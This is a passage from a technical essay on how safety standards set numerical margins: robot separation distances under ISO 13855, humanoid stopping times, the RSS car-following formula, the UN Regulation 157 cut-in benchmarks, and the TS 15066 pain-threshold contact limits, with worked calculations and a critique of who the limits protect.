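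The US OSHA rule for mechanical power presses, which dates from the 1970s, uses a "hand speed constant" of 63 inches per second (1.6 m/s) to calculate how far a light curtain must stand from the press. ISO 13855 uses 1.6 m/s for walking and 2.0 m/s for a hand. The two committees may have arrived at 1.6 m/s independently. Because the hand speeds in the two documents differ, an American press owner and a European one can install the same curtain at different distances.

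The standard's figure of 1.6 m/s is a brisk walk, and most healthy adults can exceed it without running, for example when they are late for a shift. *Comfortable and Maximum Walking Speed of Adults Aged 20–79 Years* (Bohannon, 1997) timed 230 healthy volunteers. Their average comfortable speed ranged from 1.27 m/s for women in their seventies to 1.46 m/s for men in their forties. When they were asked to walk as fast as they could, every group averaged more than 1.6 m/s. Women in their seventies averaged 1.75 m/s and men in their twenties 2.53 m/s.

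According to ISO, the 2024 edition of the standard doesn't consider running, jumping or falling. A person who trips can land with their hands a body's length ahead of their feet, and the walking speed doesn't allow for that. ISO also says that the edition applies to safeguards that protect people aged 14 and over. The earlier edition, ISO (2010), was more explicit about children. It stated that it used no data specific to them and that designers must allow for a child who might be quicker and whom a sensor might detect later. The standard therefore gives the owner who moves a UR3 into a school no approach speed for pupils under 14. The owner would have to time them, choose a percentile and write down the reason, or put up a fence.

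Parma and colleagues, by contrast, argue that assuming a constant approach speed is too conservative and makes robots halt when they don't need to. A fixed 1.6 m/s can be too low for people in a hurry and still too cautious for others, because the system treats everyone as walking straight at the robot, including someone who is standing still or walking away. They propose measuring the person's speed and acceleration with a camera and radar, and predicting how close the person and the robot will come while the robot brakes.

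The prediction still needs an assumption about what the person does next. Parma and colleagues assume that the acceleration stays constant while the robot stops, and they rely on the 0.25 m allowance to absorb any error. With their values, an arm moving at 1 m/s would need 0.55 s to react and stop. Someone who was standing still and then accelerated at 2 m/s² would cover 0.30 m in that time, slightly more than the allowance. Frequent measurement can't remove this problem, because the robot needs time to stop after it detects the change. An integrator who replaces the standard's walking speed with a measured one should therefore find out how quickly people like those in the room can start moving.

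### Assuming a slower person

Researchers sometimes choose a lower approach speed and explain why. In *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace*, Zhang, Faris and colleagues (2026) had people and UR5 arms place 3 cm blocks on a 24 cm grid. They assumed that the person approached at no more than 0.8 m/s, "considering the size of the working space". With an arm speed of 0.3 m/s, a controller reaction time of 0.08 s, a stopping time of 0.15 s and allowances of 0.12 m, the required distance was about 0.35 m.

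At 1.6 m/s the same calculation gives 0.53 m. But the people in this experiment were mostly reaching with their hands, for which the standard's speed is 2.0 m/s, and that gives 0.63 m. The argument from size has some merit because a hand needs room to speed up, but it is weakened by the fact that a simple reach peaks at nearly twice its average speed. A hand that crosses 40 cm in half a second averages 0.8 m/s and peaks at about 1.5 m/s. A camera was already tracking the participants' hands, and its data would have settled the question.

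A second difficulty is that the camera updated the hand's position ten times a second, so a movement could take 0.1 s to reach the controller. This delay is longer than the whole reaction time in the calculation, and including it would add 11 cm to the distance.

The arms sometimes came closer than even 0.35 m. Zhang and colleagues programmed them to move as if springs pushed them away from people, and used the formula only afterwards to measure the results. With the weakest spring setting, the arm spent an average of 4.6 s inside the required distance in runs of a little over a minute. The strongest setting cut this to 0.5 s. Both times would have been longer against 0.63 m, so the choice of 0.8 m/s affects how safe the method appears as well as how far away the robot should stay. This does not invalidate the experiment, which was about letting robots and people share a task without getting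 stuck, but a reader comparing two robots on "time in violation" should first check that both used the same walking speed.

### When the hazard can walk

The formula works for an arm on a bench because the arm stops in roughly the same way every time and then stays where it is, neither of which is true of a humanoid. Ding and colleagues at Siemens tested this on a Unitree G1, a small humanoid, which carried cubes between two stations in a 3 m by 1.5 m space. Conveyors closed off most of the perimeter, and a light curtain guarded the open side. When somebody broke the beam, a safety controller wirelessly commanded the robot to come to a balanced standstill.

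The robot took between 0.3 and 1.0 s to stop, depending partly on where it was in its stride. It could slow down quickly with both feet on the ground, but with one foot in the air it had to finish the step first. An integrator therefore has to set the separation distance for the worst moment in the stride. Braking harder can shorten the stopping time only up to a point, because braking too sharply can tip the robot over.

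Ding and colleagues calculated a worst-case stopping time of about 1.1 s, including the delays of the curtain, the controller and the wireless link. Nearly all of that time is due to the robot's legs. For a fixed hazard, the separation distance in ISO 13855 is the approach speed multiplied by the total stopping time, plus the intrusion distance. At 1.6 m/s, a person covers 1.76 m in 1.1 s, which is more than the shorter side of the workspace.

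Even 1.1 s may be too short. The researchers cut the wireless connection in four different ways, three times each, and the robot took between 0.5 and 1.3 s to reach a stable stand. The slowest cases include a delay before the robot registers that the connection is lost. If the rule is meant to cover a lost connection too, using 1.3 s gives a separation distance of 2.08 m. The robot stayed upright in all twelve trials, but that result is consistent with a true failure rate as high as one in five.

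The other broken assumption is that the machine stays behind its light curtain. A press or a bolted arm does, but a humanoid may be walking towards the curtain as the person walks in, so their speeds add up. A robot walking at 0.5 m/s would advance another 0.55 m in 1.1 s, which brings the total to 2.31 m before any intrusion distance. Ding and colleagues keep the separation distance manageable by restricting the robot's speed and the points it may walk to.

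They describe their result as a bounded estimate that justifies the position of the curtain, not a certified distance. When they published, they had not yet measured the full curve of stopping distance against walking speed. A certified figure would also require evidence about the software that keeps the robot upright, because the robot is safe at a standstill only while that software works. An integrator who can't rule out a fall has to add the G1's height, about 1.3 m, to the distance. In a cell of this size, that makes a fence the practical choice.

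### The gap between two cars

A self-driving car follows another vehicle that is itself moving, so it doesn't need room for its entire stopping distance. The car in front will also travel some way before it comes to rest. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, put this into a formula in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They called their set of rules Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. The minimum following gap is:

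d = v × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v + a × ρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

- d is the minimum gap, which is zero if the result is negative.
- v is the speed of the rear car and u the speed of the front car.
- ρ is the rear car's response time.
- a is the most that the rear car might accelerate before it responds.
- b is the least braking that the rear car will then apply.
- B is the hardest braking that the front car might apply.

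The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds, pessimistically assuming it is speeding up. The third is its braking distance from that higher speed. The last term subtracts the distance the front car covers while braking.

Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), and the front car may brake at 8 m/s². The rear car takes 0.5 s to respond and accelerates at 3 m/s² during that time, so it travels 10.4 m and reaches 21.5 m/s before braking. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 57.8 m to stop, while the front car stops in 25 m. The required gap is therefore about 43 m. If the rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead, its braking distance drops to 38.5 m and the required gap to about 24 m.

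These gaps correspond to 2.2 s and 1.2 s, above and below the two seconds that the Highway Code recommends. A developer could meet the formula with either, and the only difference is how hard the developer commits the car to braking. A car that relies on braking at 6 m/s² will sometimes have to brake that hard, with passengers on board and perhaps a lorry close behind. The longer gap avoids this but somewhat reduces traffic flow.

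The word "responsibility" in the name refers to blame. Under RSS, a car that keeps its minimum gap, and responds in the prescribed way when the gap becomes too short, can't be the cause of a collision with the car in front. If another driver cuts in and takes up the gap, that driver is responsible for the collision risk, and the self-driving car has to restore the distance. Similar rules cover sideways distances, right of way and places with a restricted view. If everyone obeyed the rules and the assumed values were correct, there would be no collisions. But the values also determine who is at fault. A car 30 m behind another is far enough back if b is 6 m/s² but too close if b is 4 m/s². Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues recognised this and thought that regulation should set the values. They also allowed for different values for human drivers and machines, because machines respond faster.

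The proof depends on both braking values being correct for the road the cars are on. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019), Philip Koopman, Beth Osyk and Jack Weast pointed out that braking varies with the tyres, the slope and the road surface, and that conditions can change halfway through a stop. If both cars are on ice and can brake at only 2 m/s², with the other values unchanged, the required gap is 26 m, hardly more than on a dry road. If the front car reaches a dry patch and brakes at 8 m/s² while the rear car is still on ice, the required gap is 101 m. No car keeps 101 m back whenever there might be a patch of ice, so in practice the developer decides which combinations are too unlikely to cover. Koopman and his colleagues suggested dividing the road environment into many small sets of conditions, each with its own values. They also extended the formula to cases where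 the cars would touch partway through braking even though their final stopping points are apart.

### What IEEE 2846 settles

Weast, then at Intel, Mobileye's parent company, also chaired the group that wrote IEEE 2846, a standard the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers published in 2022. It lists the assumptions about other road users that a model such as RSS must take into account in a set of common driving situations, but doesn't prescribe RSS or any other formula. The assumptions include how hard the vehicle in front might brake and how fast a pedestrian near the road might move. A developer whose model ignores any of the listed assumptions doesn't comply.

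The standard requires developers to consider the front car's hardest reasonably foreseeable braking, but doesn't set a value for it. In the example above, with the rear car braking at 6 m/s², lowering the assumed figure for the front car from 8 to 5 m/s² shrinks the gap from 24 m to 9 m. A developer using either figure has considered the front car's braking. One who chose 5 m/s² would have to defend it as the limit of what is reasonably foreseeable, which is difficult because an ordinary car can brake harder than that on a dry road. But the standard contains no threshold that an inspector could use to reject the figure.

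IEEE 2846 is about other road users, so it also leaves out the self-driving car's own braking, which accounts for the entire 19 m difference between the results for 4 and 6 m/s². Someone judging a developer's rule can still use the agreed list to decide which numbers to ask for. If the developer can't produce a value for a listed behaviour, either the rule omits that behaviour or the value is hidden somewhere in the software.

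### How UN Regulation 157 turned a driver into a threshold

Unlike the UK's "careful and competent" driver standard, UN Regulation 157 sets numerical following distances. The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted it in June 2020 for automated lane keeping, in which the car steers, brakes and accelerates by itself in its lane on motorways and similar roads. The regulation originally applied up to 60 km/h, and at that speed the car must stay at least 1.6 s, or 26.7 m, behind the vehicle in front. The RSS formula with the values used above would give 19 m or 33 m, depending on how hard the rear car is assumed to brake.

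Cut-ins are harder to regulate, because another driver decides how much room is left. The regulation can't demand that the car avoid every collision, since somebody may swerve in a metre ahead of it. It has to separate the cut-ins that a machine must handle from those that nobody could. The threshold is a time to collision, meaning the time until impact if neither vehicle changes speed. The car must avoid a collision if, when the other vehicle crosses into its lane, that time is longer than:

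w/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

Here w is the difference between the two speeds. If the other vehicle is 10 m/s slower, the threshold is 1.18 s, or a gap of 11.8 m. Multiplying the expression by w gives the gap as the familiar sum of two distances. The first is the distance needed to shed the difference in speed while braking at 6 m/s² (8.3 m), and the second is how much the gap closes during the 0.35 s delay (3.5 m). The duty also applies only if the other vehicle's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 s beforehand.

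The regulation's guidance for testers contains a more detailed benchmark, a simulated driver that it calls competent and careful. The simulation covers many combinations of speed, gap and sideways movement. The automated car should avoid every collision that the simulated driver avoids, and the guidance treats the remaining collisions as unpreventable.

The driver notices a cut-in when the other vehicle strays more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane. The driver then takes 0.4 s to judge the risk and 0.75 s to start braking, and the braking builds up to 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²) over 0.6 s. The guidance gives a source for each value. The 0.4 s comes from Japanese research, and the 0.75 s is "common data in Japan". The braking figures come from experiments in Japan and experiments by the US road safety agency. Once the other vehicle is fully in front, the driver can reach 0.85 g. This figure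 comes from the UN regulation on automatic emergency braking, so it describes a machine's braking rather than a person's.

With a speed difference of 10 m/s, this driver needs a gap of about 21 m at the moment of noticing. The gap shrinks by 11.5 m while the driver judges and reacts, and by the rest during braking. If the regulators had chosen a reaction time of 1.25 s instead of 0.75 s, the driver would need 26 m, and cut-ins at between 21 and 26 m would count as unavoidable instead of as ones the car must handle. A slower reaction makes the robot formula stricter, because the reaction is the machine's own, but it makes the UN's rule more lenient, because the reaction is the benchmark driver's. A manufacturer therefore has an interest in a slower "careful" driver, and an outsider can't tell from the label "common data in Japan" which drivers the researchers timed or which percentile they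 chose.

In 2022 the UN forum raised the speed limit for these systems to 130 km/h and allowed them to change lanes. At motorway speeds, a good driver eases off as soon as a situation starts to look awkward, whereas the driver in the original model does nothing until a cut-in is under way and then brakes hard. The revised guidance therefore offers a second benchmark, the Fuzzy Safety Model, developed by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It grades how unsafe a situation is and begins with gentle braking. *Driver Models for the Definition of Safety Requirements of Automated Vehicles in International Regulations* (2022), by Konstantinos Mattas and colleagues at the centre, compared it with the original driver model and with RSS. The models disagreed about which cut-ins were preventable, so the threshold depends on the choice of model.

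Both benchmarks have been criticized. In *How Competent and Careful Are They Really?*, Pierluigi Olleja, Gustav Markkula and Jonas Bärgman compared the regulation's models with what human drivers did in recorded cut-ins. They found enough of a mismatch to question whether the models represent careful drivers at all. Johan Engström and colleagues at Waymo, which runs self-driving taxis, object more fundamentally to the fixed reaction time. In *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conditions* (2024), they argue that people respond when events depart from what they expected, so the delay depends on how the situation develops. A driver has time to doubt what is happening when a car drifts over slowly, but not when it swerves. On this view, regulators would need to replace the fixed 0.75 s with a method for working out when a driver could have noticed each cut-in, rather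 than with a better number, and that method would have its own thresholds.

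## Setting a limit on contact: whose pain counts

A separation distance keeps the robot from touching people. Power and force limiting allows contact, but the integrator has to show that the contact stays below a force limit and a pressure limit. The evidence for these limits comes mainly from experiments in which researchers pressed or struck volunteers, a little harder each time, until it began to hurt. Some people felt pain at a third of the force that others did, so to set a single limit, somebody also had to decide how many people contact at that limit may hurt.

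### The Mainz study

In 2014, researchers at the University of Mainz completed the study behind many of today's pressure limits. DGUV, the umbrella organisation of Germany's statutory accident insurers, paid for it. These insurers cover treatment and pensions after accidents at work, so they save money when fewer people get hurt.

DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body* reports pain threshold tests on 100 healthy adults aged 18 to 66, of whom 57 were men and 40 were metalworkers. A device called an algometer pushed a small probe against 29 sites on the body with steadily increasing force, while a film on the probe recorded the pressure. The pain threshold differs between people and, according to DGUV's *Pain threshold map*, from one time to another in the same person.

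At the pad of the index finger, the median pain threshold was 58 N, roughly the weight of a 6 kg object. The most sensitive tenth of the group felt pain below 35 N, and the least sensitive tenth only above 102 N. The chewing muscle was far more sensitive, with a median of 15 N and a 10th to 90th percentile range of 9 to 26 N. Most of the variation came from differences between people. Men and metalworkers had higher thresholds, while age had only a minor effect.

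In studies at the Fraunhofer IFF, a research institute in Magdeburg, Behrens and Pliske (2019, *Human-Robot Collaboration*) found no significant difference in pain threshold between industrial workers and other people. If metalworkers do have a higher threshold, a group that is 40 per cent metalworkers will produce higher limits than a group of office workers would.

The Mainz data also gave some evidence on whether pain comes before injury. The 12,047 measurements produced 16 very small bruises on the pelvis, upper leg or calf, all from the second round onwards. Ten subjects, one in ten of those tested, were bruised. DGUV concluded that pain thresholds are a safe limit for clamping healthy people at the tested sites, but warned that the results "cannot readily be transferred to sick people". A pain limit protects against injury only if the person would feel pain first. Someone with nerve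 damage from diabetes may feel nothing at a pressure that breaks the skin, and someone taking blood thinners may bruise before it hurts.

DGUV said it would pass the results to ISO, whose committee would decide how to use them in the technical specification TS 15066 and later in ISO 10218. The researchers had supplied a range of thresholds for each part of the body, and the committee had to choose a value from each range.

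### Pain or injury

The committee also had to decide what the limits should prevent. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* describes how the insurers' institute, the IFA, began by searching the literature for injury data. The IFA published its first limits as a German recommendation, whose requirements later went into TS 15066.

In *How Safety Levels Are Decided for Cobots*, Owen-Hill (2019) writes that early drafts of TS 15066 set the limits at the onset of injury, and later drafts set them at the onset of pain. Owen-Hill was writing for Robotiq, which makes grippers for collaborative robots, and does not say who proposed the change.

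Park, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, give two reasons for basing contact limits on pain. Nobody had accurate data on the onset of mild injury, and collecting it would have meant deliberately injuring volunteers. Pain was also thought to begin at a lower pressure than injury, so a limit that prevents pain should prevent injury too. Both reasons treat pain as a substitute for injury and would hold whether or not it is acceptable for a machine to hurt someone at work.

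Roberta Nelson Shea, an American robot safety specialist who helped write the specification, came closer to that question in *Collaborative Robot Technical Specification ISO/TS 15066 Update*. She asked why a person shouldn't touch a robot if it does no harm, and when repeated contact, painless at first, becomes painful and unacceptable. A worker nudged by an arm two hundred times a shift might answer differently from a visitor nudged once.

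At a Robotiq conference in 2018, Esben Østergaard of Universal Robots called the pain limits "super-conservative, bordering on the ridiculous", as Owen-Hill reports. Pain is subjective, and lower limits mean slower robots. At the same event, Jeff Burnstein of the trade association A3 described how a supposedly safe robot had almost broken his hand. Universal Robots' *New ISO Technical Specification Is Another Positive Step* notes that the company's compliance officer, Lasse Kieffer, sat on the committee that wrote the limits, and describes the specification as a consensus and its thresholds as conservative.

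The German insurers' association, DGUV, bases the permitted strain on either the pain threshold or the onset of injury (swelling or a minor bruise), depending on the collision risk in the workplace. In another publication, DGUV classes such collisions as "unpleasant strain events" rather than injuries.

Limits based on injury would be considerably higher than limits based on pain. The Fraunhofer researchers cite early results suggesting that bruising and swelling begin at roughly three times the pain limits, and have called for a debate about including injury limits in future standards. But the evidence is thin, and Fraunhofer IFF's *head toe biomechanical thresholds protect robot operators against injuries* (2019) describes its work on the onset of injury as a pilot study.

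The move from injury to pain was also incomplete. TS 15066 took its pressure limits for clamping from the Mainz study, but its force limits came from older literature. A Korean-led study from 2024, *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, traces the force limits for impacts to research on the onset of injury. The specification set these impact limits by doubling the limits for clamping. An integrator therefore can't assume that every figure in the table marks the point where pain begins. The contents list of ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* shows that the table was in an informative annex, so it was only guidance.

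### Repeating the measurements

Between 2015 and 2019, the Fraunhofer researchers set out to replace the provisional figures with measured ones. The accident insurers paid for this work as well. 112 people of working age took part, and the researchers tested 28 of the 29 body sites. They left out the neck muscle because doctors considered the risk to nearby nerves unacceptable.

The researchers tested clamping with the same kind of algometer as in Mainz, and impacts with a pendulum weighing about 6 or 16 kg. The pendulum struck the subject slightly faster each time until the subject said "stop". Subjects wore sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds so that they would not tense their muscles before a blow. A small aluminium block with rounded edges represented the harder, narrower parts of a robot, and a foam pad 30 mm across represented its blunt surfaces.

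A control group of 11 people repeated the Mainz test of clamping pressure. Park and colleagues ran a similar test on 90 men in South Korea, using a probe of the same size. The table compares the 75th percentile of the pain thresholds at five body sites, in N/cm².

| Body site | Mainz, as used in TS 15066 | Park and colleagues | Behrens and Pliske |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forehead | 130 | 124 | 110 |
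| Back of the non-dominant hand | 190 | 234 | 180 |
| Shoulder joint | 160 | 93 | 60 |
| Abdomen | 140 | 91 | 40 |
| Calf | 210 | 99 | 80 |

The laboratories' pressure values roughly agree for parts of the body where bone lies just under the skin, but not for parts with more soft tissue. On the abdomen, the Mainz value is three and a half times the Fraunhofer one. The forces in the two studies were much closer, so a difference in how the groups measured or processed pressure is a more likely explanation than greater pain tolerance among the Mainz subjects. Behrens and Pliske wrote that they did not believe the Mainz limits represented people's actual pain thresholds, and they recommended their own values for future standards.

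Their values have weaknesses too. Eleven people are a small group, and the pressure film didn't cover the whole face of the probe, so the researchers filled the gaps by interpolation. They also lacked the budget to finish the computer analysis that might have checked the result.

The subjects also received different instructions. The Fraunhofer subjects stopped the test at the first slight pain. Park and colleagues told theirs to stop when the pain reached 4 to 5 on a ten-point scale, and described that level as half the peak pain of shutting a toe in a door. This could raise the thresholds Park and colleagues measured even if the two groups were equally sensitive.

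### The seventy-fifth percentile

A higher percentile protects more people when engineers choose a walking speed for a separation distance, but fewer when they choose a pain threshold for a contact limit. If the limit equals the 75th percentile of a group's pain thresholds, a contact at that limit hurts about three quarters of them, while the rest feel pressure but no pain.

TS 15066 used this percentile for its clamping pressures. The Fraunhofer researchers kept it for their proposed new limits, citing the existing specification as their reason. They also assumed a workforce that was 70 per cent male.

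Their figures for the breastbone show what these two choices do. They fitted a curve to the measured thresholds, and for a blunt object slowly pressing on the breastbone it gives:

F = exp(3.61 + 0.64 × x + 0.30 × ln(q/(1 − q)))

- F is the force in newtons.
- x is the share of men in the group, from 0 for all women to 1 for all men.
- q is the share of the group that feels pain at that force or below it.

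With x = 0.7 and q = 0.75, the three terms are 3.61, 0.45 and 0.33. They add up to 4.39, which gives about 80 N, the limit the researchers proposed. This is about the force of an 8 kg weight resting on a pad 3 cm across.

The researchers did not publish the shares of women and men whom this limit would hurt, but anyone can calculate them from the same curve:

| | Half feel pain at | In pain at 80 N or below | Force that spares 90% |
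|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 37 N | 93% | 19 N |
| Men | 70 N | 61% | 36 N |

A limit that spared nine women in ten would therefore be about 19 N, roughly a quarter of the proposed 80 N. The figures for women are rough because only 13 women took part in this test, along with 28 men. Even for the mixed group, the researchers put the 95 per cent confidence interval around their limit at 66 to 96 N. But the gap between the two limits is much too large for rounding or a few unusual subjects to explain.

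The 75 per cent is approximate. The formula treats a mixed group as if everyone were 70 per cent male and shifts a single curve accordingly. In a real group of 70 men and 30 women, a force of 80 N would hurt about 43 of the men and 28 of the women, 71 people in all. Properly calculating the 75th percentile for that group would raise the limit to about 86 N.

The researchers defend the limits by arguing that the onset of pain is the lowest measurable level of strain beyond discomfort. None of their tests caused even a slight injury, and they expect such limits to prevent injuries in practice. They worried more that the limits would make robots too slow. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* also defends the 75th percentile, partly because its experiments produced very few mild injuries.

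This is good evidence that force up to a person's own pain threshold usually does no harm. It is much weaker evidence about harm at the 75th percentile, because each subject stopped when it hurt. A woman who felt pain at 19 N never experienced 80 N, which is more than four times her threshold. That force might not injure her, since a person who feels pain early doesn't necessarily bruise easily, but these experiments didn't test that.

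A better argument for a high percentile is that contact should be rare. If a robot arm touches someone once a year because of a mistake, a moment of slight pain may be acceptable in exchange for working without a fence. The argument is much weaker if the layout leads to contact every day, so an integrator who relies on the 75th percentile should estimate how often contact will happen.

### The assumed share of men

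The researchers chose 70 per cent men with European factories in mind, and noted that women's actual share of the manufacturing workforce was below the 30 per cent they had allowed. The assumption has a large effect on the limit. Keeping the 75th percentile but changing the share of men gives the following limits for the breastbone:

| Group | Limit |
|---|---|
| All women | 51 N |
| Half women, half men | 71 N |
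| 70% men | 80 N |
| All men | 98 N |

An integrator could use the formula to set a lower limit for a plant where most of the workers are women. But if any women work at the machine, the woman most likely to get hurt is a better starting point than the staff average, because a robot hits one person at a time and her pain threshold doesn't depend on how many of her colleagues are men.

The proposed limits don't account for sex at many other body sites. The researchers included it only where the difference between women and men was statistically significant in at least two of their four kinds of test. The difference didn't meet that standard at the forehead, temple and jaw, but most of the tests there involved ten women and ten men. The researchers cite an estimate that a reliable comparison needs at least 41 of each, so we can't tell from these tests whether women's faces are more sensitive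 than men's.

The limits for the chest muscle are based entirely on measurements of men, because the researchers did not test this site on women, out of respect for their privacy. But the limits are meant to protect a workforce that is 30 per cent female. Some women might have agreed to the measurement with female testers and a different procedure.

The doctors ruled out testing the neck because of the danger to its nerves, so its limit is an estimate based on other parts of the body. Behrens and Pliske multiplied the jaw muscle's limit by 1.1, because the Mainz data showed similar force thresholds at the two sites. A later analysis by the Fraunhofer team used 1.2 times the temple's limit instead. For blunt clamping, the two methods give 60 N and 70 N, which are reasonably close, but neither accounts for the danger to the nerves.

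### Turning force into speed

A robot arm can't know in advance how hard a collision will be, but it can control its speed. TS 15066 therefore includes a formula that converts a force limit into a maximum speed for an impact in free space, where the person can move away afterwards:

v = F/√(μ × k)

- v is the speed at which the robot and the body part approach each other.
- F is the permitted force.
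- k is the stiffness of the body part, meaning the force needed to compress it by a given distance.
- μ is the reduced mass, which combines the mass of the body part (m) and the moving mass of the robot (M) as μ = m × M/(m + M).

The formula treats the body as a spring. At contact, the energy available to compress it is ½ × μ × v². At the greatest compression, the spring stores F²/(2k), and setting these energies equal gives the formula. The reduced mass μ is always smaller than either mass, because both the robot and the person can change speed during the collision.

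For the chest, TS 15066 uses a mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 25 N/mm, or 25,000 N/m. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017) gives the same stiffness for its test equipment, compared with 10 N/mm for the abdomen and 150 N/mm for the forehead. As the robot's mass, TS 15066 counts half the mass of the moving parts plus the full load, so an arm with 20 kg of moving parts carrying 5 kg counts as 15 kg.

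The reduced mass μ is then 40 × 15/55 = 10.9 kg, and √(μ × k) is 522. TS 15066 allows 140 N for clamping the chest and twice that, 280 N, for an impact. The maximum speed is therefore 280/522 = 0.54 m/s.

Other force limits give very different speeds for the same arm:

| Force limit for a blunt impact on the chest | Maximum speed |
|---|---|
| 280 N, from TS 15066 | 0.54 m/s |
| 110 N, proposed by Behrens and Pliske for the breastbone | 0.21 m/s |
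| About 30 N, which would spare 90% of women | 0.06 m/s |

The last row comes from the Fraunhofer team's curve for impacts, which for the breastbone is based on data from only ten women and ten men. At 6 cm/s, the arm would take more than 15 seconds to cross a metre, so few factories would use it, which is the practical reason for accepting some pain. An integrator can also reduce the force in other ways. For example, if the arm and its load counted as 2 kg instead of 15 kg, the 110 N limit would allow 0.50 m/s.

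Much of the difference between the first two rows arises because TS 15066 sets the impact limit at twice the clamping limit. Yamada and other researchers found in the 1990s that people tolerate about twice as much force in a brief impact as in slow clamping. Behrens and Pliske found that the ratio depends on the body part, and was as high as 2.8 at a finger joint but only 1.2 at the breastbone and 1.1 at the temple. Doubling is therefore too generous for the chest, even if the clamping limit is right.

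The mass of the body has a small effect on the permitted speed. Using 20 kg instead of 40 kg for the chest raises the speed only from 0.54 to 0.60 m/s, because the result depends mostly on the mass of the robot, which is lighter. Stiffness has more effect. If the robot hits a part of the chest that is twice as stiff, the permitted speed falls from 0.54 to 0.38 m/s.

The Fraunhofer researchers acknowledge that modelling tissue as a spring is a considerable simplification, because real tissue gets stiffer as it compresses and absorbs some of the energy. The measured force also depends on how the person stands. In the Korean-led experiments, 37 young men sat or stood without straps and could move back when the pendulum hit the shoulder muscle or thigh. The resulting limits were lower than those in TS 15066 but higher than those from Fraunhofer, where the subjects were strapped in place. The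 two studies also used different striking surfaces, so the straps may not explain the whole difference between their limits.

The calculated speed can be unsafe for two other reasons. The formula limits how fast the robot and person approach each other, so if the limit is 0.54 m/s and someone leans towards the arm at 0.3 m/s, the arm may move at only 0.24 m/s. The formula also assumes that the person can recoil. If the arm pins someone against a wall, the lower clamping limit applies, and the motors may keep pushing after the arm has stopped. The controller then has to limit the motor force directly, and the worker needs a way to get free.

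The integrator has to check pressure separately from force, because a blunt surface may exceed the force limit while staying within the pressure limit, and a narrow edge may do the opposite. DGUV treats the application as failing if it exceeds either limit. Rounding an edge or adding padding can fix excess pressure without slowing the arm, and the integrator can confirm the result with a device that measures both force and pressure.

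### The limits since 2025

When ISO published TS 15066 in 2016, it expected the force and pressure values to change in later editions, the trade magazine Drives & Controls reported. The contact limits moved to Part 2 of ISO 10218 in its 2025 revision.

DGUV says that revision was meant to include verified limits in the standard. It also reports that the Fraunhofer results have gone to the standards committees and will count in "the next revision". It doesn't list which of the 2016 values the committee changed. Anyone updating an old risk assessment therefore needs to compare the two tables body region by body region, because a newer date may not mean newer measurements. The abdomen is a good place to start because the Mainz and Fraunhofer pressures differ most there.

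DIN's *Collaborative Safety* lists a new ISO project, ISO/AWI 15066-1, on "biomechanical thresholds and data". It began on 23 June 2025 and is run by a working group on biomechanical data and test methods. Its title covers contact with "robots or moving machine parts", so the results may eventually apply to other machines as well. This project is probably the best place to object to the 75th percentile or the assumed share of men.

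### Children, older people and homes

None of these studies included children, and hardly any subjects were over 66. The Mainz and Fraunhofer researchers recruited working-age adults, and Park and colleagues tested only men aged 20 to 50. The Korean-led impact study planned to include women, but too few applied. All of the studies excluded people with certain medical conditions.

These choices made sense for a factory standard. TS 15066 doesn't apply to non-industrial robots, though ISO suggested its principles could be useful elsewhere. DGUV's guidance likewise excludes household, service and medical robots. A manufacturer that quotes these limits for a robot in a kitchen or care home is using them outside their stated scope.

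ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, including some for use in the home. In the 2014 edition, ISO acknowledged that there were no comprehensive, internationally recognised pain or injury limits for collisions. ISO has been revising the standard to cover service robots more generally. A revision can improve the risk assessment procedure, but ISO can't specify safe contact forces for children or frail people until somebody collects the evidence.

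Extrapolating from adults is risky. Park and colleagues found that men under 30 had lower pain thresholds than older men at every site, by 3 to 33 per cent, whereas the Mainz researchers found that age made little difference. Neither result shows what happens at age six or eighty. In older people, pain thresholds may not be the main concern, because thin skin and fragile bones can narrow the gap between pain and injury, and a push that would only annoy a young worker can make an older person fall.

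The speed formula can also be misleading when the person is small. If a child's chest has an effective mass of 10 kg instead of 40 kg and the adult force limit stays the same, the formula raises the permitted speed of the 15 kg arm from 0.54 to 0.72 m/s, because a lighter body moves away more easily. In practice, the robot may knock the child over.

The limit that applies depends on the person's height. A typical six-year-old is about 1.15 m tall, so a robot arm that would brush an adult's forearm can hit the child in the face. For blunt clamping, Behrens and Pliske propose 100 N for the forearm muscle and 50 N for the jaw muscle, both measured on adults. DGUV's factory guidance tells integrators to lay out the workplace so that the robot can't touch anyone's head, but a family can't arrange its kitchen to always keep a child's head away from the robot.

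Repeating the Mainz study on children would be hard to justify to an ethics committee, because it would mean deliberately causing them pain for the sake of a product. Researchers could instead study accident records, test artificial body parts or measure how far children's tissue compresses under painless loads. Until such evidence exists, a designer of a home robot has no measured contact limit for a child. The designer can make the arm light and soft and keep it slow near people, or have it stop before it touches them. If the robot's task requires touch, as lifting a patient does, the manufacturer needs evidence from people like those who will use it.

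## Choosing a margin between safety and efficiency

Whoever sets a safety margin also decides how much working time to give up for it. Engineers can calculate this loss for a robot by solving the separation formula for speed, which gives the highest permitted speed at each distance. A similar calculation for traffic gives how many fewer cars an hour a lane can carry when the following gap is longer.

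### What a margin costs

The highest speed a robot may use near a person is:

V = √(H² + (A × R)² + 2 × A × D) − H − A × R

Here D is the distance to the person, minus the allowances for reach and position error. As before, H is the person's approach speed, A is the robot's braking, and R is the robot's reaction time.

Suppose the person is 1.5 m away, the allowances total 0.33 m, and the robot reacts in 0.2 s and brakes at 2.0 m/s².

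| Assumed approach speed | Highest robot speed | Time to move 1 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 m/s | 1.14 m/s | 0.9 s |
| 1.6 m/s | 0.72 m/s | 1.4 s |
| 2.0 m/s | 0.57 m/s | 1.7 s |

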